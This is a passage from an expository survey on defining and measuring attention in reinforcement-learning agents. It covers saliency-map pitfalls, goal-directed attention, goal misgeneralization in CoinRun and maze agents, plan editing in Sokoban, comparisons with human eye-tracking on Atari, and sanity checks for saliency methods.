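Kaplan and Hafner define attention as selective, but a network may be slightly sensitive to every pixel. Researchers often scale a map so that its largest value is the brightest, so an agent that depends weakly on many scattered pixels can have a map as bright as that of an agent that responds to one object. A profile made of percentages hides the same difference. A researcher can ignore scores below some threshold, but the number of things the agent counts as attending to then depends on the threshold.

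Redundant cues create the opposite error. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives the example of a network with two inputs, either of which is enough to produce the full output. When both are present, removing one doesn't change the output, and the gradient is zero. In the corridor, the agent might wait if it receives either a picture of the enemy or a warning light. Erasing each in turn would suggest that it uses neither. Erasing both together would reveal the dependence, but a map of 256 patches has 32,640 pairs to test.

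Methods that divide a fixed total among the inputs avoid the zero but still reduce the score. An earlier version of the same work, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), describes an input whose score drops from 0.5 to 0.25 when a second, equally informative input appears, even though the network treats the first input exactly as before.

Altering a picture can also produce something the agent has never seen. Greydanus and colleagues used a blur instead of grey squares, because the edges of the squares add new information. But a blurred ball never appears in the real game either, so the network may be reacting to the unfamiliar image rather than the missing information. In chess, Puri and colleagues had to forbid removing the king, because the resulting position would be illegal. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four approaches, including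 one that blurs circles and one that covers the picture with random masks.

Removing information can't show that an agent's action depends on something being absent. An empty square may be the reason for a chess move, but there is no piece on it to remove. Similarly, blurring a patch of plain black leaves it black, so the patch scores zero even if the agent advances only because that part of the screen is empty.

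The choice of method affects the numbers too. When Beylier and colleagues included the background in their Pong profiles, gradients and blurring put more than 60% of the saliency there, while relevance propagation put more on the objects. For the Atari games and Pong, the broad findings held under every method they tried, including the finding that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on bricks. With the moving buttons, gradients gave a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically conclusive.

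Whether researchers sum or average relevance over an object's pixels can even reverse a ranking of objects. Suppose a wall of bricks covers 400 pixels with a relevance of 0.01 each, and the ball covers 4 pixels with 0.25 each. Summing gives the bricks 4 and the ball 1, while averaging gives the bricks 0.01 and the ball 0.25. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between algorithms in Breakout, since the bricks were the same size for all of them. But it is much less safe to conclude that a DQN agent attends more to the bricks than to the ball.

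Beylier and colleagues found direct evidence of this bias when they doubled the size of the ball in Pong. Attention to the ball was substantially higher even before training, when the network could not yet have learned to attend to anything. A profile of objects also leaves out relations between them, such as the distance from the ball to the paddle, which may be what the policy uses.

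## Attention as the pursuit of a goal

The corridor agent is heading for a door outside its view. Under the last of the five definitions, an agent attends to whatever matters for its goal, so the door can still be its focus. This definition is hard to apply because we have to find out what the goal is.

### State, plan and goal

Kaplan and Hafner take the definition from the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, who described attention as "intentionally-directed perception". They first set it out for robots in a 2004 conference paper and developed it in 2006. In their scheme, an intentional action starts from a state S, aims at a goal G and follows a plan P, which may take many steps. The agent uses attention to monitor the plan, picking out the features that show whether it is getting closer to the goal.

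In the corridor, S is the agent holding a key ten tiles from the door, G is the open door, and P is walking to the door and unlocking it. The distance to the door matters, as does an enemy that might block the way, but the score counter doesn't, even if its attention weight is large.

Several plans can serve one goal. If the enemy blocks the corridor, the agent may wait or go around, but its goal is still to reach the door.

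Kaplan and Hafner acknowledge that many self-regulating devices would satisfy this scheme. A thermostat, for example, starts from a cold room, has a target temperature and monitors progress towards it. In their view, the complexity comes from plans that contain other plans, and from having to decide between them.

### Two robots and a toy bunny

Goals, plans and attention are internal, so an observer has to infer them from outward signs. Gaze partly reflects visual attention, movements reflect the plan, changes in the environment reflect the goal, and expressions of joy or disappointment reflect progress. Gaze can also be evidence of a plan. In one of Kaplan and Hafner's examples, Mary sees John look at his watch while they are talking and infers that he intends to leave soon. Most learned agents offer fewer signs because they have no facial expressions and often no gaze.

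Because gaze is only a sign, two agents can look at the same object without sharing attention. Kaplan and Hafner describe four such cases:

- A toy squeaks and both robots turn to it, or both notice the one pink ball among blue ones. Each robot responds passively and ignores the other.
- Both robots are searching for something to play with and happen to see the same ball. They are attending actively, but neither notices the other.
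- One robot looks at a new toy. The other follows its gaze, having learned that this often leads to something interesting. The first robot pays no attention to the follower.
- Both robots look at a toy bunny, and each knows that the other is looking. One wants to play with the bunny, while the other is drawn by its colour.

The bunny example is the hardest case for the other definitions. Both robots have the same gaze, and a saliency map might highlight the same patch of the image for each. They differ only in which aspect of the bunny matters to them, and a map of locations can't show that. A researcher could find the difference by changing the bunny's colour, which should affect one robot much more than the other.

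Kaplan and Hafner define joint attention as a coordinated, collaborative interaction in which each agent has the goal of attending to the same aspect of the environment. It has four prerequisites. The agents must be able to detect each other's attention, for example by following gaze, and to manipulate it, for example by pointing. They must also be able to coordinate socially, for example by taking turns, and to interpret others' behaviour in terms of goals and plans, which is called intentional understanding. Children have all four abilities at about eighteen months. In 2006, Kaplan and Hafner found no robot that had achieved joint attention, and they considered intentional understanding the least investigated prerequisite. The Tartu grid worlds addressed only manipulating attention.

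### Does attention need a goal, or agency need attention?

*Attention as a Minimal Criterion of Intentionality in Robots* (Kopp and Gärdenfors, 2001) uses attention as a test of whether a robot has intentions. The paper's robot, R1, picks bricks off a conveyor belt. It looks purposeful because its arm follows a brick when someone moves it, but it works entirely by stimulus-response rules. When two objects were on the belt, R1 often failed to grasp either.

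Kopp and Gärdenfors conclude that R1 was unable to attend to one object. They propose that an attentive robot must identify the relevant objects, select one, direct its sensors towards it and keep its focus on it. They argue that this requires an internal representation of the object that is partly independent of the current input, and that the robot then has a minimal form of intentionality. Their account also allows attention to something absent. For example, a person looking for chanterelles is attending to yellow mushrooms even if there are none in the forest.

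Putting two objects in front of a robot is a practical test, but passing it proves less than Kopp and Gärdenfors suggest. A robot with a fixed rule to grasp the leftmost brick would also pass, because it would choose one brick and stay with it, at least while the bricks kept their order. The requirement that an agent direct a sensor also excludes every agent that receives the whole screen at once.

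The argument in *There Is No Agency Without Attention* (Bello and Bridewell, 2017) runs the other way, from agency to attention. It distinguishes three grades of control:

- A thermostat maps inputs to responses in a fixed way.
- A deer that smells a bear while drinking can weigh up hypothetical outcomes.
- A person can also consider explicit norms about what to do, choose to break them, and stay committed to a choice despite distractions.

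Bello and Bridewell argue that people need attention both to choose and to stay committed. Choosing requires considering actions, goals and norms together. Someone trying to stay committed to eating healthily may have to avoid a café that sells doughnuts, which requires knowing how seeing them will affect her.

They conclude that "there is no human-level agency without control of attention," which is a narrower claim than their title. It doesn't imply that simpler agents lack attention, or that an agent with attention has goals. Bello and Bridewell say that a learned policy is enough for the lowest grade of control, which needs no attention. On Kaplan and Hafner's scheme, however, even a thermostat could be said to act intentionally. Because so much depends on the choice of criterion, it is more useful to ask what a researcher could measure.

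### Changing the task but not the scene

Kopp and Gärdenfors mention a traveller in an unknown town who notices restaurants when hungry and hotels when tired. The town is the same, so the difference must come from the traveller's needs. The same comparison works for an agent that receives a written mission with each observation. An experimenter can keep the observation fixed, change the mission, and see which parts of the scene start or stop affecting the agent.

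Suppose there is a ball on the agent's left, a box on its right and a flashing light on the left wall. The table gives made-up probabilities that the agent turns left.

| Scene | Mission: fetch the ball | Mission: fetch the box |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Ball erased | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Light erased | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The ball affects the agent only when the mission is to fetch it, so this is goal-directed attention. The light adds 0.1 under both missions, so it influences the agent whatever the goal, as the squeaking toy does. A single saliency map from the first mission would highlight both the ball and the light without showing this difference. Researchers can also compare gaze or attention weights across goals. The search for gaze heads in vision-language models did this by keeping a comic strip fixed and changing which panel the question was about.

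Many agents have only one task, so researchers cannot change the mission. They can instead make an object useless and see whether it still affects the agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that received a whole grid maze as text and had to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it.

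Fewer than 3% of the moves were non-optimal, and some of those would have been towards the key by chance, so the 75% is less dramatic than it sounds. Another maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the key is a distraction or a minor second goal. If it is a distraction, a definition of attention that counts only what matters for the goal leaves out something that affected the agent.

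### The misread goal in CoinRun

Behaviour can also suggest a goal that the agent doesn't have. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that seemed to be pursuing the coin until the researchers moved it. Even after that test, the agents could have learned either to reach the wall or to move right, because the coin had always been next to a wall at the end of the level.

To separate these, the researchers made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so the policy had learned to move right, not to reach the wall. The value estimate, however, was highest just before the wall and fell once the agent had passed through. The coin's presence had no discernible effect on it. As with the tunnel in Breakout, the answer depends on which output a researcher examines.

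The gradient saliency map for the value estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, so the map alone was not enough to rule out the coin as the agent's goal.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere in the test levels.

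Langosco and colleagues also propose a measure of whether a path is goal-directed. They compare the path's probability for an agent pursuing some goal with its probability under a policy with no goal. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, although it was going to the wrong place. A policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when started from a new position had a probability of about 7%. But the calculation needs a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, and Langosco and colleagues say it quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

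### Moving the cheese inside the network

Researchers can also look for the goal inside the network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the top right corner.

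In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after accounting for walking distance, which suggests that the sight of nearby cheese sets off the pursuit. The agent therefore seems to have had at least two goals, and the maze influenced which one it pursued.

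The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 that track the cheese. They tested these channels by replacing their activity with activity from a different maze. This changed the agent's most probable action at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

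The researchers then redirected the agent by setting one of the 32,768 numbers in this layer to a high value. The agent often ignored the cheese and went to the target, the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited number. To score each edit, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct path to the target. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track it. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach.

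These edits may change what the network perceives rather than its goal. A high value in a cheese channel resembles a false sighting of cheese. Mini and colleagues also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, and the agent often behaved as if it had not perceived any. Adding it did not make the agent more likely to go there, although it might have if the vector set how strongly the agent pursued cheese. The agent also sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Activity in these channels shows where the network locates the cheese, but not whether the agent is pursuing it.

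### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban the goal is the same in every level, so an observer needs to know the agent's plan. Besides the probes that predict box pushes, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square. Both kinds of probe can also predict that the push or step will never happen.

Each possible answer corresponds to a list of numbers, w, that the probe learned. To make the network represent that answer at a square, the researchers added w to its activity g there:

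g′ = g + w

They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Editing the network's last layer this way made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% when they added random lists of similar size. The agent pushed a box the long way in 80.6% of trials, compared with 4.1% with random lists. Edits to the first layer were less effective for boxes, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% with random lists. The levels were handmade, 25 of each type plus rotated and reflected copies, so these rates may not hold for ordinary puzzles.

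The plans also develop before the agent acts. In some examples, the agent first planned an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stay still for the first five steps, its internal plan predicted its later actions better. This looks more like the deer's weighing of hypothetical outcomes than the thermostat's fixed response, so Bello and Bridewell's lowest grade of control seems too low for this learned policy.

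Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a similar Sokoban network stores its plan in individual channels, which a researcher can read without a probe. Erasing what 59 of these "path channels" carried over from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Editing the channels for box and agent movements produced the intended next action in 88.1% of cases. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of structure in four other trained networks.

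These plans are close to an ideal measure of goal-directed attention. They identify the squares the agent intends to use, even if those squares are empty and far away. But the plans are unusually easy to find in these networks, because the networks' internal activity keeps the layout of the board.

### Is the goal in the agent or in the observer?

A sceptic can say that a "goal" is only an observer's interpretation. R1 seemed to pursue the brick until there were two bricks. The CoinRun agent seemed to pursue the coin, but its behaviour in training fitted at least three goals equally well. Kaplan and Hafner describe a more radical view, that only living organisms can have goals and machines can only simulate them, but decline to take a side.

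The interventions are the best reply to the claim that a plan is only an observer's summary of what the agent did. The agent took the long route after a researcher wrote that route into the network, and an observer's summary could not have caused that. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) states that changing a causal feature should change behaviour predictably, but it warns that such edits are fragile and can have unintended effects. The random edits in Sokoban are a useful control because they show that merely disturbing the network usually isn't enough to produce the chosen route.

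The reply is weaker where researchers can read a goal from the network but can't change behaviour by editing it. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the language model's internal map of its maze. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that the model was often pursuing its goal with a faulty map. Overall, though, its moves fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one. The model's actions changed only when the researchers edited every layer at once; editing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map was ineffective. Decoding information from a network does not establish that the network uses it, as *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) points out.

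An observer's interpretation can also be right or wrong. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that infers an agent's beliefs, desires and goal from its path. The researchers edit an inferred belief or desire and record which goal the model predicts. They then put a simulated agent in the same edited mental state and check which goal it pursues. This works because the simulator's mental states are explicit and can be set directly. A learned agent has no explicit list of mental states to check an interpretation against.

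Even a successful edit doesn't settle how to describe the goal. The maze agent would go to the edited location whether it was after cheese or after anything that activates those channels. To decide between these descriptions, a researcher has to change the object itself. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Like the second robot with the bunny, it had been following the colour.

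## Does an agent's focus have to match human gaze?

Several researchers have recorded where people look while playing a game, mapped an agent's focus on the same game, and scored the agent by how closely the two agree. Whether this is fair depends on how attention is defined. An agent with a movable sensor has something like eyes, so its fixations can reasonably be compared with a person's. If the agent instead receives the whole screen in full detail, it never has to look anywhere, and its attention weights or saliency map measure something other than gaze. Under the goal-directed definition, the comparison makes sense only if the agent and the person are pursuing the same goal.

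### Recording people at play

Most of this work relies on one set of recordings. *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) describes 117 hours of play by four amateurs on 20 Atari games. An eye tracker sampled their gaze 1,000 times a second, with an average error of 0.4 degrees of visual angle on a screen about 45 degrees wide.

The game paused on each frame until the player pressed a key, and holding the key down ran it at 20 frames per second instead of the usual 60. At full speed, a player's action comes about a quarter of a second after the frame that prompted it, so the recording would pair actions with the wrong frames. The slower pace also gave players time to look around. In one simple scene from Frostbite, a player made a single fixation and acted after 217 milliseconds, while a more complicated scene took several fixations and more than a second. The recordings therefore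 show people playing carefully, and in eight games their scores matched or beat the world record.

To compare these fixations with an agent's map, researchers turn them into a heat map. They replace each point with a round blur, usually with a standard deviation of one degree, and scale the result to sum to one. The blur allows for tracking errors and for uncertainty about how much a person sees around the point of fixation. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, warn that the width of the blur can change the scores considerably.

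Agents reach situations that the human players never met, so the frames a researcher wants to study often have no recorded gaze. Zhang and colleagues trained a network for each game to predict the heat map of human gaze from recent frames, and many comparisons use such predictions instead of real eye movements.

### Two comparison scores

Let Q be the human map and P the agent's map. The first common score is Pearson's correlation coefficient, the covariance of the two maps divided by the product of their standard deviations:

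CC = cov(P, Q) / (σ_P · σ_Q)

The first score, the correlation coefficient, is 1 if the agent's and human's maps rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation. The second is the KL divergence with the human map first, KL(Q ‖ P), measured in nats. Researchers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The human map weights each term, so the score is worst when the agent's map is nearly blank where the person looked.

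Suppose a screen has four regions: the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score. One map puts 0.97 on the ball and 0.01 on each of the other regions. The other map puts 0.49 on the ball, 0.49 on the paddle, and 0.01 each on the bricks and the score.

| Human map | Agent's map | CC | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball only | Ball and paddle | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Ball and paddle | Ball only | 0.58 | 1.57 |

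The correlation is the same whether the agent adds a region or misses one, but the KL divergence is two and a half times as large when it misses one. Adding a region still increases the KL divergence, because any weight on the paddle reduces the weight on the ball.

### How agreement changes with training

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), Guo, Zhang and colleagues applied both scores to agents trained with PPO on Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest. They made the agents' saliency maps by blurring patches of the screen, then compared the maps with predicted human gaze on 100 frames per game.

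The average correlation was 0.17 before training and 0.32 afterwards. For comparison, the gaze network's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with where people actually looked. Trained agents therefore resembled people only loosely, and about half of that resemblance was there before training. Guo and colleagues explain that even an untrained network responds to visually prominent features.

Agreement with humans also rose as the agents' scores improved, with an average correlation of 0.81. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both tend to rise during training and there were only about ten saved versions per game. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps became more human-like even though the agents never scored a point. A comparison of agents trained with different algorithms is more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.63 between agreement and score over five games.

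Agreement with human gaze also depended on the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards. Agreement was highest with a discount factor of 0.9, which is lower than the usual 0.99. In Breakout, agents trained with 0.9 were mainly sensitive to the ball, while those trained with 0.9999 were mainly sensitive to the display of remaining lives. The 0.9 agents also scored 15% higher than the 0.99 agents in Seaquest and 18% higher in Ms. Pac-Man.

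Guo and colleagues then looked at the frames just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, agreement with human gaze was lower than usual, and in one example the agent's map missed an enemy that people would look at. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, agreement was higher than usual. The researchers interpret the lower agreement as a failure of perception and the higher agreement as a poor decision based on the right information. The second interpretation is less secure because the important objects are close together when a ghost is about to catch Pac-Man, and this alone may make the two maps agree more.

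Results were similarly split in late stages of the games, which the agents had never reached. Agreement fell in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where new kinds of objects appear, and rose in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, where familiar objects become faster and more numerous.

### Wider maps and the pull of the centre

Saran, Short and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, noticed that a strong Breakout agent was sensitive to more of the screen than people look at. They didn't want to count this as an error, since a person can use something without looking at it. They therefore used the KL divergence to measure whether the agent's map covered the regions people look at.

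Agents covered human gaze best in the game they were trained on, with divergences between 1.72 and 3.55. Maps from other games scored between 3.13 and 14.61. But the margin for Phoenix was tiny, with the Phoenix agent's maps scoring 3.55 and the Ms. Pac-Man agent's maps scoring 3.59. This test also can't show whether an agent's focus moves when a person's gaze does, because a single fixed map of the usual places in each game might pass it.

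*Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display* describes people's tendency to look earlier and more often near the centre of a picture, whatever it contains. Photographers tend to put their subjects there, and *Weighting the factors affecting attention guidance during free viewing and visual search* adds that the centre may be a good place to start looking because the eye sees sharply in only one small area. An agent's map that favours the centre will therefore partly agree with human gaze by default. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) argues that models of image-based saliency should be compared with a baseline that has this centre bias rather than an even spread.

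The shuffled AUC score makes that correction by testing whether a map gives higher values to the places where people looked in the current frame than to places where they looked in other frames. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that always favours the centre scores about 0.5, the same as chance.

*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) evaluates an attention layer added to a standard Atari network. The layer didn't hurt the agents' play, and the paper describes the resulting maps as a close match to human attention. Yet the design's shuffled AUC, for which chance is 0.5, was between 0.45 and 0.53 in four of the five games and 0.66 in Space Invaders.

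The driving game Enduro shows why the correction matters. The same design scored higher than the other designs on a measure that doesn't adjust for the centre, with values where people looked averaging 1.6 standard deviations above the mean of its map. But its shuffled AUC was only 0.53. Much of the apparent agreement probably came from people and the agent both favouring the middle of the road.

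These studies are several years old and tested the small networks and Atari algorithms of the time. Later researchers have measured more directly which parts of the screen a player's decisions depend on, using the same measure for people and agents.

### Finding the important regions from play alone

*Revealing Covert Attention by Analyzing Human and Reinforcement Learning Agent Gameplay* (Krauss and Yairi, 2025) derives a map of relevant regions without eye-tracking. One network receives the last four frames and selects cells from a 21 × 21 grid. A second network predicts the player's next action from the selected cells. Training rewards correct predictions and penalises selecting too many cells, so the final selection is a small part of the screen that is enough to predict what the player does.

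They applied this to human play from Atari-HEAD and to trained agents in six games. Earlier studies compared two different kinds of evidence, an agent's sensitivity and a person's eye movements. Here the same procedure produces both the human and agent maps.

In the masking test, Krauss and Yairi hid most of the cells and trained new networks to predict actions from the rest. They then found the smallest share of cells that kept accuracy at 97% of its maximum:

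| Game | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Freeway | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 11.2% | 6.6% |
| Seaquest | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| Space Invaders | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| River Raid | 6.4% | 4.8% |

Human actions needed fewer cells than agents' actions in every game except Enduro, which supports the earlier finding that agents rely on more of the screen than people do. The test did not go below 2%, so the true human figures for Freeway and Seaquest may be lower.

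The maps also predicted human actions better than gaze did. With 16% of the cells visible, accuracy was 3.9 percentage points higher than with an equally large region chosen by predicted gaze, even though the gaze map combined about three seconds of eye movements. Krauss and Yairi point out that this is unsurprising, because they trained one map to predict actions and the other to predict gaze. The action predictions may also use information from outside the selected cells, because the first network receives the whole screen before choosing them. Its choice can carry information about the hidden cells, as it seems to have done for the agent that steered by patches of noise.

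To compare the maps with gaze, they divided the share of predicted gaze inside the selected cells by the share of the screen those cells cover. If 5% of the screen contains 20% of the gaze, the score is 4. A random selection scores 1 on average. They also scored a centre baseline, which selects the same number of cells as the human map, but takes those nearest the middle of the screen.

The human maps averaged 3.75, the agents' maps 3.25 and the centre baseline 2.92. This is the order one would expect if human decisions depend on what people look at, but six games are too few to be confident in any of the gaps (p = 0.065 for humans against agents, p = 0.159 for humans against the centre). In Space Invaders, the agent's map matched gaze better than the human map did. In Enduro, the centre baseline scored 5.05 and the human map only 3.36. The human map did best against the centre baseline in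 Freeway, where it scored 5.57 and the baseline 1.68.

The score may also favour smaller maps. Suppose one map selects the 2% of cells around the peak of the gaze, and these contain 12% of the gaze. Its score is 6. A second map that selects the same cells and another 4%, for a total of 18% of the gaze in 6% of the cells, scores only 3, although it covers everything the first map does. The human maps are usually smaller, which could account for some of their lead.

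Finally, Krauss and Yairi trained new agents that received only part of the screen's features. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent with the full screen scores 1, agents limited to the human decision maps scored 1.10, which was not reliably different from 1. Agents limited to predicted gaze scored 0.52, worse than the 0.68 of agents that received only what the decision maps filtered out. Both kinds of map had an average weight of 16%, but the decision map could let cells through partially, while the gaze map turned each cell fully on or off. This difference may have helped the agents that used decision maps. Still, in this setup, what people looked at was not enough for an agent to learn to play well.

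### When the maps agree

The optimistic explanation for agreement is that the person and the agent have both found the objects that matter. Guo and colleagues' study provides some support for this. Trained agents' maps were closer to human gaze than to maps of motion or of visually prominent features, so the agents were not just responding to whatever moves or stands out.

Besides favouring the centre, an agent's map could match human gaze by following the player's own figure, which is often important to both the person and the agent. None of these studies tested a map that marks only the figure's position, a gap that Krauss and Yairi acknowledge. Without that baseline, some of the agreement could merely reflect the figure's position.

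Adding up gaze over a whole episode can also hide differences. In *CR-Eyes*, Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) trained Atari agents with a movable window and a penalty for large eye movements. Early in a game of Seaquest, the agent's overall heat map was close to a human one, but its scanpaths were not, and it regularly missed things that people would check, such as approaching enemies.

Even perfect agreement with human gaze would not show that an agent uses an object the way a person does. The Pong agents that failed without the enemy's paddle had human-looking maps.

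### When the maps differ

A difference between human gaze and the agent's focus can reveal a fault. If people look at an enemy but the agent's map is blank there, and the agent then runs into the enemy, a reasonable first guess is that the agent perceives it poorly.

An agent often has no reason to look where a person does. In Seaquest, a player can glance at the oxygen bar occasionally and remember the level, while an agent without memory has to get it from the latest frames. The bar may therefore appear on the agent's attention map but not on the human gaze map, even though both the agent and the player use it. Counting this difference as an error would penalise the agent for not seeing and remembering as a person does.

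Human gaze is also only a proxy for human attention. It misses covert attention, and *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (Krauss and Yairi, 2026) suggests that what it misses is important. Krauss and Yairi trained networks to predict human actions in all 20 Atari-HEAD games, then removed everything more than about 6 degrees from the point of gaze, leaving at most about 9% of the screen. The networks' advantage over always guessing the most common action fell by 35–44%. Removing the gaze maps but leaving the picture intact reduced it by less than 3%.

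This doesn't prove that the players were attending to the edges of their vision. They might have remembered an object they had looked at a second earlier, or the network might have found a clue that they never used. The rest of the screen also mattered more in some situations than in others. In about a third of them, the area around the gaze was nearly enough to predict the action, but in almost a quarter, removing everything else cut accuracy from about 85% to below 40%.

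Gaze can also include irrelevant things. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses gaze to train agents that imitate people, notes that even an expert may get distracted by them. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a full-speed game of Freeway in which the player is looking at a red car when a pink one hits the chicken. An agent whose map highlighted the pink car would not have matched the player's gaze, but it would have been attending to the right car.

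### Gaze as a hint during training

Human gaze can help train an agent even if it isn't the standard for judging the agent's focus. Zhang and colleagues found that adding predicted gaze to an imitating agent raised its game score by an average of 115%. Saran and colleagues later showed that some of this gain came from the larger network, because replacing the gaze input with a second copy of the picture also helped. Saran and colleagues' own method adds no parameters. During training, it penalises the network for having little activity where the demonstrator looked, and it needs no gaze data afterwards. With 15 minutes of demonstrations per game, this method nearly doubled the average score of a basic imitating agent.

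Human gaze seems to work best as a weak training signal. *GazeAct* (2026) describes robots that learned to handle objects from human demonstrations, with a penalty for attention maps that differed from the demonstrator's gaze. Real gaze led to more successes on every task than artificial targets, including ones based on the centre of the image. But the best weight for the penalty was only 0.001, and a weight of 10 gave worse results.

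## How a claim about attention can be tested

Nobody has a record of what a learned agent was attending to, so a map of its attention can't be checked directly. Looking sensible doesn't show that the map is correct. A map of Pong that highlights the ball looks right because viewers already know from the game that the ball matters. The maps of some Pong agents highlighted the ball even though those agents failed without the enemy's paddle.

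The viewer also supplies the explanation connecting the map to the agent's behaviour. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* cites a published claim about Seaquest, that a diver is "noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy". This claim seems hard to disprove because it doesn't specify how an agent that misunderstood the diver would differ from one that shoots at anything in front of it.

### Scrambling the network's weights

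A saliency map should at least depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the map at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't explain what the trained network learned. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the maps with those from normally trained networks.

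| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Effect of a tiny change to each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Activity of the last convolutional layer, weighted by gradients | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradients, with negative values discarded on the way back | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up as the picture fades in from blank, multiplied by the pixel values | Mixed |

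With integrated gradients, scrambling disrupted which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it, but a bird in the picture stayed recognisable in the map. This is because the method multiplies by the pixel values, which puts the bird into the map whatever the network has learned. The maps that failed outright resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in any picture without using a network.

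Some agent studies rely on relevance propagation. Adebayo and colleagues note that a common version of it is equivalent, in some networks, to multiplying gradients by pixel values, so its maps may show outlines that come from the picture itself. Comparing two networks on the same pictures partly guards against this, because an outline that appears in every map can't explain why DQN agents' maps favour the bricks in Breakout and A2C agents' maps don't.

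The test results also depend on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests because its maps highlighted the right object and looked different from a random network's maps. It may have failed earlier tests because their pictures showed only one object, so any method would outline the same thing.

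### Benchmarks on Atari agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André applied the scrambling test to DQN agents on four games, using 1,000 game states from each. Most methods passed, but the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues failed because its maps changed little when the output layer was random. Replacing the blur with black circles hardly helped. Scoring only the change in the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes in every action, largely fixed the problem.

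They also used an insertion test, which starts with the whole screen hidden and uncovers about 1.2% of it at a time, beginning with the pixels the map ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. These are the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man:

| Hidden pixels are | Output measured | Flat patches | Blurring | SARFA | Random masks | Meaningless random map |
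|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Value of the situation | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Black | Advantage of the action | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Noise | Value of the situation | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
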